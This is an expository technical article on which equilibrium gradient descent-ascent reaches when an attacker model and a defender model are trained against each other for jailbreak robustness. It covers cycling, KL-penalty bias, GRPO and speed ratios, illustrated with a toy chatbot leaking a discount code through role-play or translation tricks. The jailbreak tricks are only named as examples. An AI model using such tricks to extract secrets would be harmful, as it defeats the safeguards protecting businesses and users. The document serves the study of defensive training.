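# Which solution concept gradient descent-ascent reaches in attacker-defender training of language models

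## The attacker-defender game and the solutions it could reach

Attacker-defender training is a way of making a language model harder to misuse. One model, the attacker, learns to write prompts that cause another model, the defender, to fail. The defender learns to answer those prompts safely while staying useful to ordinary users. Developers have long done something similar in rounds, where testers look for "jailbreaks" (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and engineers then train the model to resist the ones they found. But this training may do little against later attacks. Training the attacker and defender in one loop lets each adapt as the other changes.

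Two models with opposed goals form a game in the mathematical sense, and researchers who build or analyse such games usually name a solution as their target. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) targets a Nash equilibrium, *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) targets a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and other papers target a Stackelberg equilibrium. Training repeatedly moves each model's parameters a small step in the direction that helps against the current opponent. These steps are not guaranteed to reach the solution named in the paper, and the parameters can instead settle somewhere else or circle without settling.

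### Two models, a judge and a score

Suppose a shop's chat assistant knows next month's discount code and must keep it secret. The attacker writes a prompt, perhaps asking the assistant to play a shopkeeper who mutters the code aloud, and the assistant, as the defender, replies. A judge, usually another language model, reads the exchange and scores it 1 if the code leaked and 0 if it did not. The average score over many exchanges is the expected harm, V(x, y), where x is the defender's parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, and y is the attacker's. Training changes x to lower V and y to raise it.

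A defender could bring this V to zero by refusing every request, even harmless ones. Published training loops therefore include innocent requests and count refusing them as a failure, and V can cover this kind of failure too. In the loop of Liu and colleagues, the attacker rewrites some innocent prompts to look suspicious, and the defender loses reward for refusing them.

With a single V, the defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object to this zero-sum setup because an attacker rewarded for any defender loss can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They give the two models separate rewards. A Nash equilibrium is still defined in such a game, but it no longer gives an upper bound on harm, because an attacker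 with a different reward might do more damage than the one in training.

### The updates

Gradient descent-ascent is the simplest way to play the zero-sum game with neural networks. The gradient ∂V/∂x is the direction in which a change to the defender's parameters raises harm fastest, so the defender steps against it. The attacker steps along its own gradient, ∂V/∂y:

x(t+1) = x(t) − η · ∂V/∂x, taken at x(t), y(t)

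y(t+1) = y(t) + τη · ∂V/∂y, taken at x(t), y(t)

Here η is the defender's learning rate, which sets the size of its steps. In this simultaneous form, both players compute their gradients at x(t) and y(t). In the alternating form, one player updates first, and the other computes its gradient using the first player's updated parameters. If the defender moves first, for example, the attacker computes its gradient at x(t+1) and y(t).

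The speed ratio τ is the attacker's effective learning rate divided by the defender's. Fiez and Ratliff (2020) centre their analysis on this ratio in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*. A developer can set it through the learning rates or the number of steps each model takes. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, point out that with small steps, simultaneous updates at ratio τ behave essentially like one defender step followed by τ attacker steps. Wen and colleagues freeze one model while the other takes a block of steps, then swap, so block lengths also affect τ. A very long block would bring the model being trained close to a best response, the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent.

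Training stops at a rest point, where both players' updates are zero. A rest point is stable if training returns to it after a small disturbance, and a stable rest point is spurious if it is not the kind of equilibrium sought. Gradient descent-ascent can end at a spurious rest point, depending partly on τ.

For language models the gradient itself is an estimate, because a judge's verdict on sampled text has no usable derivative. The loops rely on reinforcement learning instead: the model tries several outputs, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Wen and colleagues do this for both players with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and turns each reward r into an "advantage":

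advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the defender writes four replies to the shopkeeper prompt. Three keep the code secret and get a reward of 1, and one leaks it and gets 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each safe reply an advantage of +0.58 and the leak an advantage of −1.73. The update shifts probability from the leak to the safe replies, with a cap on how much any single update can gain from changing a reply's probability. A practical benefit, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), is that the group's average replaces a separate critic model, which is typically as large as the model being trained. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method relies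 on many samples per prompt because an advantage measures only how a reply compares with the others in its group.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the step size. When 1% of outputs succeed, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so in a large group the step is roughly ten times what the plain gradient would give. When 50% succeed, it is only twice the plain-gradient step. The effective τ can therefore drift during a run even if the configured learning rates stay fixed.

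GRPO can also stall when every output in a group earns the same reward. All the advantages are then zero, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the gradient vanishes, apart from a penalty term described below. An attacker whose sampled prompts all fail therefore stops learning, and the pair appears to have reached equilibrium even if a prompt the attacker has never sampled would succeed.

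### Who commits first, and what it costs

Now suppose the shop's assistant can guard well against only one trick at a time. One setting protects against role-play, and another protects against requests to translate its instructions into French. The attacker can use either trick. Each figure below is an invented probability that the code leaks.

| | Attacker uses role-play | Attacker uses translation |
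|---|---|---|
| Defender guards against role-play | 10% | 90% |
| Defender guards against translation | 60% | 40% |

If the defender commits first and the attacker sees that choice and responds as well as it can, guarding against role-play leads to a 90% leak rate and guarding against translation leads to 60%, so the defender guards against translation. This is the defender-led Stackelberg point, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied firms that move before their rivals. It is also the minimax point, because the defender chooses x to minimise the highest leak rate the attacker can reach by choosing y.

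The attacker does 20 percentage points worse if it has to commit first instead of moving second. Announcing role-play would get it 10%, because the defender would guard against role-play, and announcing translation would get it 40%. The best it can do is therefore 40%, which is the attacker-led Stackelberg, or maximin, point.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In symbols, for every alternative x′ and y′,

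V(x, y′) ≤ V(x, y) ≤ V(x′, y).

No cell of the table qualifies, because in each one a player gains by switching. In the 10% cell, the attacker gains by switching to translation, which moves play to the 90% cell. The defender then gains by switching guards (40%), the attacker by returning to role-play (60%), and the defender by switching guards again, which returns play to the 10% cell.

Randomising removes the difficulty. Suppose the defender guards against role-play in one conversation out of five and against translation in the other four. Role-play then succeeds with probability 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50%, and translation with probability 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%, so the attacker cannot beat 50%. An attacker that uses each trick half the time succeeds 50% of the time against either guard, so the defender cannot push the rate lower. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and it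 makes no difference which player announces its odds first. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has this property once both players may randomise. Jin and colleagues cite a later extension to continuous games.

The attacker may know the probabilities of the draw but must not know its result. An attacker who can reopen the chat gets a fresh draw each time, and the probability of succeeding at least once in five attempts is about 97%. Allowing repeated attempts makes this a different game with a different V, but the possibility is still relevant to a developer interpreting a per-attempt figure.

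The order of commitment may still matter a good deal for a single trained attacker-defender pair, even though language models sample their words at random. The theorem applies if each player can choose any probabilities over its outputs, but training adjusts network parameters, and V as a function of those parameters does not have the shape the theorem requires. One remedy would be to randomise over whole networks. Jin and colleagues show that drawing at random from a finite collection of parameter settings can come close to the randomised equilibrium, but the collection size required by their bound grows with the number of parameters.

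The minimax point suits the usual situation after release, when the model is public and attackers can study it at leisure, because the minimax value limits what the best attacker can achieve. A Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives the same limit, and retraining the defender against the current attacker would gain nothing. The maximin point is much less useful to a developer. Its 40% leak rate holds only against one attacker whose attack the defender already knows, and the same defender leaks 60% of the time once that attacker changes its attack.

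### Two meanings of "first"

A developer releases the model before attackers write to it, but in each conversation the attacker's prompt comes before the model's reply. These two orders are compatible because the defender's policy is a rule that covers every possible prompt, and the developer can fix that rule before attackers write any prompts.

Papers mix up the order in which the players commit to policies with the order in which they send messages. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) names the defender as leader. Its introduction explains that, in deployment, the defender commits to a robust safety policy while anticipating the attacker's best response. The game it then defines follows the order of messages instead. After the attacker's opening query, each round consists of the defender's response followed by the attacker's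 next prompt, so the defender leads by one message.

That ordering suits the danger under study. An assistant that declines a role-play request but offers a safer tip avoids an immediate failure but may give the attacker material for a follow-up. Still, giving one response before the attacker's follow-up is a weaker form of leadership than publishing a whole policy. The payoffs also don't reward helpfulness. The defender gets −1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else, so refusing everything is already optimal in the formal game.

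Zhu, one of the same authors, reversed the roles that year in *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025), where the user who writes the prompt is the strategic leader and the language model responds. The model reacts to the prompt it receives and need not know the probability with which the user chose it. Liu and colleagues also have the attacker move first in each round. They write their objective with the attacker's choice on the outside and the defender's on the inside, which is formally the attacker-led game, and they name a Nash equilibrium as the endpoint. In the unrestricted game over probabilities, the attacker-led and defender-led forms have the same value, but for particular networks the values may differ.

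Subgame-perfect equilibrium concerns the order of moves within a conversation. As Wen and colleagues define it, the defender's reply must be optimal for every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends, and the attacker must choose its prompts in view of those replies. Nash equilibrium is a weaker condition. Suppose an attacker sends only translation requests, which succeed 40% of the time despite the defender's best efforts. Requests for a poem about the discount code don't affect V because the attacker never sends them. The Nash condition requires only that the attacker would not gain by switching to poem requests. A 39% leak rate on poems therefore satisfies it, but violates subgame perfection if the defender could easily bring that rate to zero.

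The difference matters to a developer because the public will send prompts that the training attacker never tried. Both teams prove safety theorems for their chosen equilibrium, under assumptions that deserve separate scrutiny. If the defender could set its reply to every prompt independently, the two orders would not conflict, because the best policy to publish would consist of the least harmful reply to each prompt. They can conflict when, as in the table, getting better at one prompt makes the defender worse at another.

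### What gradient steps can find

A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current parameters, so it cannot show whether an attack far away in parameter space would do better. Gradient methods can therefore be expected to find only local solutions, in which each player's parameters are compared only with nearby alternatives.

Calculus supplies tests for them. Write A for the matrix of second derivatives of V with respect to x, C for the matrix with respect to y, and B for the mixed derivatives, which measure how a change in y alters the defender's gradient. The notation "≻ 0" means that a surface curves upward in every direction, and "≺ 0" that it curves downward. Both solutions below require ∂V/∂x = 0 and ∂V/∂y = 0. The remaining conditions, from Jin and colleagues, are:

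- strict local Nash point: A ≻ 0 and C ≺ 0
- strict local minimax point: C ≺ 0 and A − B C⁻¹ Bᵀ ≻ 0

At both the Nash point and the minimax point, V is at a local maximum in the attacker's parameters, so the attacker cannot improve by a small change. At the Nash point, V is also at a local minimum in the defender's parameters when the attacker's are held fixed. The minimax condition accounts for the attacker's reaction through the term containing B, so it can hold even where V curves downward in the defender's parameters with the attacker's fixed.

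The same paper gives the example V = −x² + 5xy − y², where the defender controls x and the attacker controls y. At x = y = 0, A = −2, B = 5 and C = −2. If the attacker stays at y = 0, V becomes −x², so the defender can lower harm by moving in either direction, and the point is not a Nash point. If the attacker can respond, its best reply to any x is y = 2.5x, which makes V equal to 5.25x². Any move by the defender then increases harm, so x = 0 is its best commitment. The formula gives the same result, since −2 − 5 × (−½) × 5 = 10.5 is positive. Whether training stays at such a point plausibly depends on how quickly the attacker reacts, and so on the speed ratio.

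With the players' roles reversed, the maximin conditions are A ≻ 0 and C − Bᵀ A⁻¹ B ≺ 0. A strict local Nash point satisfies both the minimax and maximin conditions, so it is a local solution whichever player moves first.

Local Nash points may not exist. For V = sin(x + y), the two players' curvatures always have the same sign, so no point is a local minimum for the defender and a local maximum for the attacker. A global minimax point exists whenever V is continuous and the parameters stay within closed bounds, but gradient steps may be unable to settle there. Jin and colleagues give the example V = 0.2xy − cos y, where the defender's best commitment is x = 0. The attacker then has two equally good replies, y = π and y = −π. Increasing x makes the reply at π more harmful, and decreasing x makes the reply at −π more harmful. But against either reply alone, the defender's gradient is not zero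 and moves it away from x = 0. A defender facing two equally good jailbreaks could be in the same position.

Even if training finds a local solution, the developer has assurance only against attackers that small adjustments to the current one would produce. Someone who attacks the model with a new idea may fall far outside that range.

### Exploitability and the KL penalty

Exploitability measures how far a pair is from Nash equilibrium: it is the amount a player could gain by switching to a best response.

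attacker's possible gain = max over y′ of V(x, y′) − V(x, y)

defender's possible gain = V(x, y) − min over x′ of V(x′, y)

Both gains are zero at a Nash equilibrium. In the bottom right cell of the table, where the leak rate is 40%, the attacker could gain twenty points by returning to role-play and the defender could gain nothing. Some authors combine the two gains into one number. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses the average, which here would be ten points. *ApproxED* (2023) trains strategies to reduce an estimate of exploitability directly, as an alternative to methods that tend to cycle or diverge.

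Nobody can compute an exact best response to a large language model. For games such as poker, chess and Go, Timbers and colleagues proposed a substitute, which is to freeze one player, train a new opponent against it, and record how well the opponent does. In principle, the result is a lower bound on the frozen player's exploitability, since a better opponent may exist. In a simplified form of two-player poker where the true exploitability is known, their trained opponent recovered 98.9% of it for a player that acts at random, but only 69% for a player that always calls.

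Ordinary matches can be even more misleading. In Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, a strong general player beat one trained agent by 0.72 points a game, while opponents trained specifically against that agent beat it by about 2.2 points a game. A defender's record against the attacker it trained with may similarly understate how exploitable it is.

One more ingredient changes which equilibrium is on offer. Most of these loops add a KL penalty, which charges a model for moving away from a reference model's output probabilities. The reference is usually the model as it stood before this training. For a policy π, a reference π_ref and a strength β, the charge is

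β × the average, over outputs sampled from π, of log(π / π_ref).

Paulus and colleagues apply a penalty to both players to keep them close to their reference models and their text human-readable. The penalty changes the game, and the solution of the new game is a regularised equilibrium.

The shop's table shows that the difference can be large. Suppose both reference models choose each of their two options half the time, harm is measured from 0 to 1, and β = 1. At the new equilibrium, the defender guards against role-play 48% of the time, up from 20%, and the attacker uses role-play 43% of the time, down from 50%. The leak rate between them is 52%, close enough to the original 50% that a developer would see little wrong in the training curves. But attackers outside training face no KL penalty. One who always asks for a translation gets the code 64% of the time, which is worse for the shop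 than the 60% it could have guaranteed without randomising. With β = 0.1, the gap nearly disappears, with a leak rate of 50.5% in training and 52.3% against the unpenalised attacker.

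## Matching one defence to one attack: why training can cycle

In the shop's game, favouring either guard makes the other trick more rewarding for the attacker. Call p the probability that the defender guards against role-play, and q the probability that the attacker uses role-play. Multiplying out the four cells of the shop's table gives

V = 0.5 − (p − 0.2)(q − 0.5)

The equilibrium is at p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, and it helps to measure both players from there. Let x = 0.2 − p, which is how much more often than at equilibrium the defender guards against translation. Let y = q − 0.5, which is how much more often than at equilibrium the attacker uses role-play. Then V = 0.5 + xy. The constant has no effect on the gradients, so while both probabilities stay between 0 and 1, gradient training on the table is the same as gradient training on

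V = xy

The Nash equilibrium is now at x = y = 0. But V has no curvature in either player's own parameter, so a player that drifts away isn't pulled back. Suppose the defender starts with x above zero, guarding against translation too often. The attacker shifts towards role-play, so y rises. The defender responds by lowering x, but y keeps rising until x reaches zero. By then the attacker uses so much role-play that the defender overshoots and neglects translation. The attacker then shifts back towards translation, and the pattern repeats in the other direction.

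### Updating together and taking turns

For V = xy, the simultaneous updates are

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηy(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + ηx(t)

Squaring both lines and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

x(t+1)² + y(t+1)² = (1 + η²) · (x(t)² + y(t)²)

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by half a per cent per step, so after 100 steps the pair is 1.64 times as far away as when it started. The distance grows because the joint step is always at right angles to the line from the equilibrium, so it follows the tangent of a circle centred on the equilibrium and ends slightly outside it.

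Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. At η = 0.1, a lap takes about 63 steps and adds 37% to the distance from equilibrium, while at η = 0.01, it takes about 628 steps and adds 3%. Changing the speed ratio doesn't help in this game either, although it can determine the outcome in games where V curves in the players' own parameters. In the shop, the spiral must stop growing once a probability reaches 0 or 1, but this doesn't bring the pair to equilibrium.

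With alternating updates and the defender first, only the attacker's line changes:

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηy(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + ηx(t+1)

Substituting these into x² − ηxy + y² gives the same value as before the step. For η below 2, the points that share a value of this expression form an ellipse around the equilibrium. The pair stays on its ellipse, so alternating training neither diverges nor converges to the equilibrium. With η = 0.1 the ellipse is almost a circle, about 5% longer than it is wide.

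Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, proved the general version for games of this form with any number of parameters and no limits on their values. If the learning rates are small enough, alternating play stays within bounds, keeps away from the equilibrium, and returns arbitrarily close to almost any starting point infinitely often. The proof partly relies on the fact that alternating updates preserve volume. A set of starting points can change shape during training, but its volume can't shrink, so the set can't collapse onto the equilibrium. Simultaneous updates make the volume grow.

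Other learning rules besides plain gradient steps also return to their starting point, a behaviour called recurrence. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of rules in which each player favours whatever would have done best against the opponent's past play, with a term that smooths the choice. The paper calls this term a regulariser, but unlike a KL penalty, it changes the update and not V. In continuous time, the limit of very small steps, almost every path is recurrent if the game is zero-sum and has an equilibrium that gives every action some probability. The shop's table has such an equilibrium.

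Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that in other zero-sum games, play drifts towards the actions that appear in some equilibrium and then cycles among them. It can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomises in it. If the shop found one guard that worked best against both tricks, and role-play remained the stronger trick against it, training would settle on that guard and role-play. This kind of cycling depends on defences that trade off against each other.

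### The average can be good when the last checkpoint is not

The average of a cycling run can still approach equilibrium. Adding up the defender's updates over T steps makes all the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

average y = (x(0) − x(T)) / (ηT)

and the attacker's updates give

average x = (y(T) − y(0)) / (ηT)

Under alternating play, x and y stay on a bounded orbit, so the numerator of each fraction stays bounded while the denominator grows. The averages therefore shrink towards zero at rate 1/T, while the pair itself keeps circling at the same distance. Theorists call the latest pair the last iterate and distinguish its convergence from that of the average.

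Under simultaneous play with a fixed step size in the unlimited game, the spiral eventually grows too fast for averaging to correct. The classical remedy is a step size of about 1/√T for a run of T steps. For example, with η = 0.1 and 100 steps from x = 1 and y = 0, the last pair is 1.64 from equilibrium and the average pair is 0.26 from it. Taking turns also seems to help when parameters have limits, as probabilities do. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) proved that the average converges at a rate of 1/T under alternating play when the equilibrium gives every action some probability. Their numerical worst-case calculations suggest that under simultaneous play the average converges no faster than 1/√T.

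A developer normally releases the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), which in the shop example can leak the code more often than the equilibrium defender would. Suppose alternating training circles the equilibrium at a distance of 0.1. The defender's probability of guarding against role-play then swings between 10% and 30%, but the leak rate during training stays between about 49.5% and 50.5%. A new attacker that studies the released model does better. It uses role-play every time against a defender at 10% and always asks for a translation against a defender at 30%. Either way the code leaks 55% of the time, compared with 50% for the equilibrium defender.

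The training curve doesn't show when the defender is weak, because V depends on the product xy. The leak rate is exactly 50% both when the defender is at its best (x = 0) and a quarter of a cycle later, when it is at its worst (y = 0).

One way to deploy the average is to draw a saved checkpoint at random for each conversation. Checkpoints that guard against role-play 10% and 30% of the time would together do so 20% of the time, the equilibrium rate. But Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) point out in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that storing and running every past version of a large language model is impractical. Averaging the networks' weights into a single model takes little compute, but the result need not behave like the average of the models. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, rule out weight averaging for networks trained against each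 other because the theory behind averaging requires V to be convex-concave, meaning that V never curves downward in the defender's parameters or upward in the attacker's.

Picking the best saved checkpoint is more practical. In the toy game, the defender passes through x = 0 twice per cycle even though the pair never reaches equilibrium, so testing each saved defender against the best attack on it would find a good one. But a defender with billions of parameters may never have all of them near their equilibrium values at once.

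### A penalty stops the spiral

Suppose each player now pays for moving away from zero. The defender minimises and the attacker maximises

xy + (λ/2)x² − (λ/2)y²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The simultaneous updates become

x(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)x(t) − ηy(t)

y(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)y(t) + ηx(t)

Squaring and adding as before, each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by

(1 − ηλ)² + η² = 1 − 2ηλ + η²(1 + λ²)

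Training converges when this is below 1, which means

η < 2λ / (1 + λ²)

With λ = 0.1, the limit on η is about 0.198. At η = 0.1, the distance from (0, 0) falls to 61% of its starting value after 100 steps, whereas without the penalty it would have grown to 164%. The penalty adds the missing curvature, which makes (0, 0) a strict local Nash point.

Training is slow when the penalty is weak. Even at the best step size for each penalty, cutting the distance tenfold takes about 460 steps with λ = 0.1 and about 46,000 with λ = 0.01.

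Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, proved a much more general result for an algorithm they call magnetic mirror descent. Each update improves the player's score subject to two penalties, one for distance from the current policy and one for distance from a fixed "magnet" policy. When distance is measured by KL divergence, the magnet penalty has the same form as the KL penalty in language-model training.

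In convex-concave zero-sum games with exact gradients, the last iterate converges to the regularised equilibrium, and a measure of its distance from it shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The proof requires a step size η ≤ α/L², where α is the strength of the pull towards the magnet and L measures how sharply the gradients change as the players move. In the toy game L is 1, so the condition for the method's slightly different update is η ≤ λ. If α is zero and distance is Euclidean, the method becomes gradient descent-ascent and cycles or diverges at every step size.

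### An anchor in the wrong place

The penalty above worked so well partly because it pulled both players towards the equilibrium. A developer doesn't know where the equilibrium is, and anchors the defender to whatever reference model is available. Let the defender's penalty be (λ/2)(x − x₀)², and leave the attacker's as it was. The condition for convergence doesn't change, but setting both gradients to zero gives

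y + λ(x − x₀) = 0

x − λy = 0

and therefore a rest point at

x = λ²x₀ / (1 + λ²)

y = λx₀ / (1 + λ²)

Training now converges reliably, but to the wrong point. For small λ, the defender's error is roughly λ²x₀ and the attacker's is roughly λx₀, so misplacing the defender's anchor displaces the attacker more than the defender. This happens because the attacker's displacement balances the anchor's pull on the defender.

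The formula closely matches the earlier KL calculation for the shop. In that calculation, both reference models chose each option half the time, so the defender's anchor is x₀ = 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and the attacker's is zero. For probabilities near one half, a KL penalty of strength β is close to a squared penalty with λ = 4β. With β = 1, the formula gives the same probabilities as the KL calculation for both players, to the nearest percentage point. With β = 0.1, the best unpenalised attacker succeeds 52.1% of the time under the formula and 52.3% with the exact KL term.

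Despite this agreement, a language model differs greatly from the toy example. Its KL penalty applies to output probabilities, each of which depends on billions of shared parameters, and V may have many rest points. The toy example makes it plausible that a KL penalty can steady training while shifting its endpoint, but it is no guide to how large β should be.

The same bias appears in games more complicated than the shop's. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet, or reference policy, remains somewhat exploitable however long it runs. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, measured this exploitability in five small games whose equilibria are all known, including Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. The players' combined exploitability ended at 0.08 to 0.25 when the reference was fixed and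 was not an equilibrium. The median fell to 0.00005 when the reference started at an equilibrium and training periodically reset it to the current policy.

Leal's games have many equilibria that do equally well against an opponent that plays a best response but can perform differently against weaker opponents. The choice of reference largely determined which of these equilibria training reached. With larger steps, training failed to converge in two of the games. In a third, it reached low exploitability, but the equilibrium differed noticeably between random seeds, so a single run could have given a false impression of where training leads.

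Resetting the reference also removes the bias in the toy game. In each round, training runs until it settles, and the developer then moves both players' references to where they settled. This multiplies the references' distance from equilibrium by λ/√(1 + λ²). With λ = 0.4, which corresponds to β = 0.1 in the shop, five rounds leave less than 1% of the original error. The other common remedy is to weaken the penalty gradually. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) reports that with either remedy, methods of this type eventually converge to a Nash equilibrium under certain ways of representing strategies. For magnetic mirror descent itself, *NashDreamer* states that its authors know of no convergence proof when the reference (the "magnet") moves or the penalty fades.

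### Looking one step ahead

Other corrections stop the cycling without an anchor. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradients at the place it would reach, then returns to the starting point and steps using those gradients instead. For V = xy, the result is

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηy(t) − η²x(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + ηx(t) − η²y(t)

The last term in each line is what a penalty with λ = η would add if its anchor were exactly at the equilibrium. The distance again falls to 61% of its starting value after 100 steps at η = 0.1, but here the rest point doesn't move, and the method can be used without knowing where the equilibrium is. Each step requires a second gradient calculation.

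Optimistic methods avoid most of that cost by reusing the previous gradient to predict the next one. The defender's update is

x(t+1) = x(t) − 2η · ∂V/∂x(t) + η · ∂V/∂x(t−1)

and the attacker's is the same with the signs reversed and gradients taken in y. If the opponent is moving steadily, the change in the gradient since the last step is a fair forecast of its next change. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the last iterate of this method converges in games of the form V = xᵀAy, where x and y are lists of parameters and A is a matrix. *Interaction Matters* (2018) strengthened the result to exponentially fast convergence when A is square and invertible.

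Daskalakis and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data. In a small example where the generator only had to learn the mean of a distribution, ordinary gradient training cycled around the answer. Momentum, a gradient penalty and extra training steps for the second network narrowed the cycle but did not remove it. The optimistic version converged and remained stable with sampled gradients if the batches were reasonably large.

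The guarantees extend somewhat beyond convex-concave games. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) proves that adding an extragradient step gives convergence for a wider class, and includes an example in which the plain method spirals outward and the corrected one converges. But no general theorem covers two deep networks. Convergence can also be slow. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews proofs that the last iterate of both methods converges at a rate of only 1/√T when the bound has to hold for every game of a given size. Another popular optimistic method, which multiplies each action's probability by a factor based on its score, can take arbitrarily long to converge.

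### Learning from sampled scores

The calculations so far used exact gradients, but language-model training has only a judge's scores on sampled text. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) studies players who see their own scores but not what the opponent did. After T rounds, the exploitability of the average iterate can fall as T^(−1/2), but no method can guarantee a rate better than T^(−1/4) for the last iterate. At these rates, reducing exploitability tenfold takes about 100 times as many rounds for the average and 10,000 times as many for the last iterate.

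In the shop example, both guards do equally well against the attacker's equilibrium mix, so the defender can't tell from its scores which guard to use more. The defender can learn almost nothing from an attacker close to its equilibrium strategy. An average strategy avoids this problem because the individual attackers during training can be far from equilibrium, which lets the defender learn from them.

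Players can close this gap if they see each other's actions. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose last iterate converges at a rate of T^(−1/2) when both players have this information. A developer who trains both models does see every prompt and reply. But the algorithm estimates the payoff for every pair of actions and then solves the estimated game, and there are far too many possible prompts and replies to do that.

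Cai and colleagues found a way to turn convergence of the average strategy into convergence of the last iterate. Each player uses the running average of the strategies that an ordinary learning algorithm proposes, so the player's latest strategy is that average. With exact gradients, this gives a last-iterate rate of 1/T that worsens only slowly as the number of actions grows. For neural networks, this again raises the problem of how to average them.

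Some researchers have applied these corrections to language models, but in a different game. Two models answer the same prompt, a judge picks the better answer, and the aim is to find a model that no other model beats more than half the time. Zhou and colleagues apply an extragradient method to this game with a KL penalty, and prove that the last iterate converges exponentially fast to the regularised equilibrium. Noisy gradients leave some error. At a fixed learning rate, this error grows as 1/β² as the penalty's weight β shrinks, so reducing the bias from the penalty makes training more sensitive to noise. The proof also assumes that every possible response has its own adjustable parameter, which is not true of any real language model.

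*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives last-iterate guarantees for policies whose parameters are shared between responses, which is closer to practice. Its basic method may need a strong KL penalty to converge. A second method removes that requirement by solving a series of more strongly penalised games, much as resetting the anchors did in the toy example. In both papers, the two players have the same task and a single model can play both sides. An attacker and a defender have different tasks, and sometimes separate rewards that don't sum to zero, so neither proof applies directly to their training.

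## Three small games that show how learning speed decides who leads

In V = xy, harm has no curvature in either player's own parameter, and changing the speed ratio τ could not stop the cycling. When V does curve, τ can decide both whether training settles at a particular point and which player becomes the leader. A slow learner's choices stay in place long enough for the other player to respond to them, much as if the slow learner had committed first. The slower player, whether attacker or defender, therefore tends to become the leader.

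Three games that can be solved by hand show how learning speed decides which player leads. In the third, training settles at a point that is neither player's Stackelberg point.

### A test for stability

Give each player one parameter and put a rest point at x = y = 0. Close to that point, a smooth V looks like

V = ½ax² + bxy + ½cy²

plus a constant. Here a, b and c are the single-number versions of the second-derivative matrices A, B and C. One simultaneous step changes x by −η(ax + by) and y by τη(bx + cy). In matrix form, the step multiplies the pair's displacement from the rest point by I + ηM, where I is the identity matrix and M has the rows

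(−a, −b)

(τb, τc)

The two eigenvalues of M are the rates at which a disturbance grows or shrinks. They add up to the trace of M and multiply to its determinant:

trace = τc − a

determinant = τ(b² − ac)

If η is small enough, the disturbance dies out when both eigenvalues have negative real parts. This happens exactly when the trace is negative and the determinant is positive. A positive determinant rules out two real eigenvalues of opposite sign, and the negative trace then makes both real parts negative. The rest point is therefore stable when

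τc < a and b² > ac

A strict local Nash point has a > 0 and c < 0, so it passes at every speed ratio. Other rest points may pass at some ratios and fail at others.

### Game A: the attacker must be fast

Let

V = −x² + 2xy − y²/2

In the shop example, x can again measure how far the defender leans towards guarding against translation, and y how far the attacker leans towards role-play. The term 2xy has the same role as xy did before. The term −x² means that specialising in either guard makes the defender more effective against an attacker that stays balanced, and −y²/2 means that specialising lowers the attacker's payoff.

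If the attacker stays at y = 0, the defender can reduce harm by moving x away from 0 in either direction, so the origin is not a Nash point. But the attacker's best reply to any x is y = 2x, which gives V = x². A defender that expects this reply does best at x = 0, so the origin is the defender-led Stackelberg point.

Here a = −2, b = 2 and c = −1. The determinant is 2τ, which is always positive, and the trace is 2 − τ, so the origin is stable only when τ exceeds 2. The trace is the difference between two competing rates, because the defender's own curvature pushes the defender away from the origin at rate 2 while the attacker's own curvature pulls the attacker back at rate τ.

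The defender's gradient, −2x + 2y, also shows this. If the attacker has not yet reacted, the gradient step moves the defender further out. Once y passes x, which is halfway to the attacker's best reply, the step brings the defender back, but a slow attacker reaches that point too late.

With η = 0.1 and τ = 1, the disturbance grows by a factor of about 1.06 per step, though the factor varies somewhat within each turn of the spiral. After 100 steps, the disturbance is almost 300 times as large. With τ = 4, it shrinks to about 0.2% of its starting size after 100 steps.

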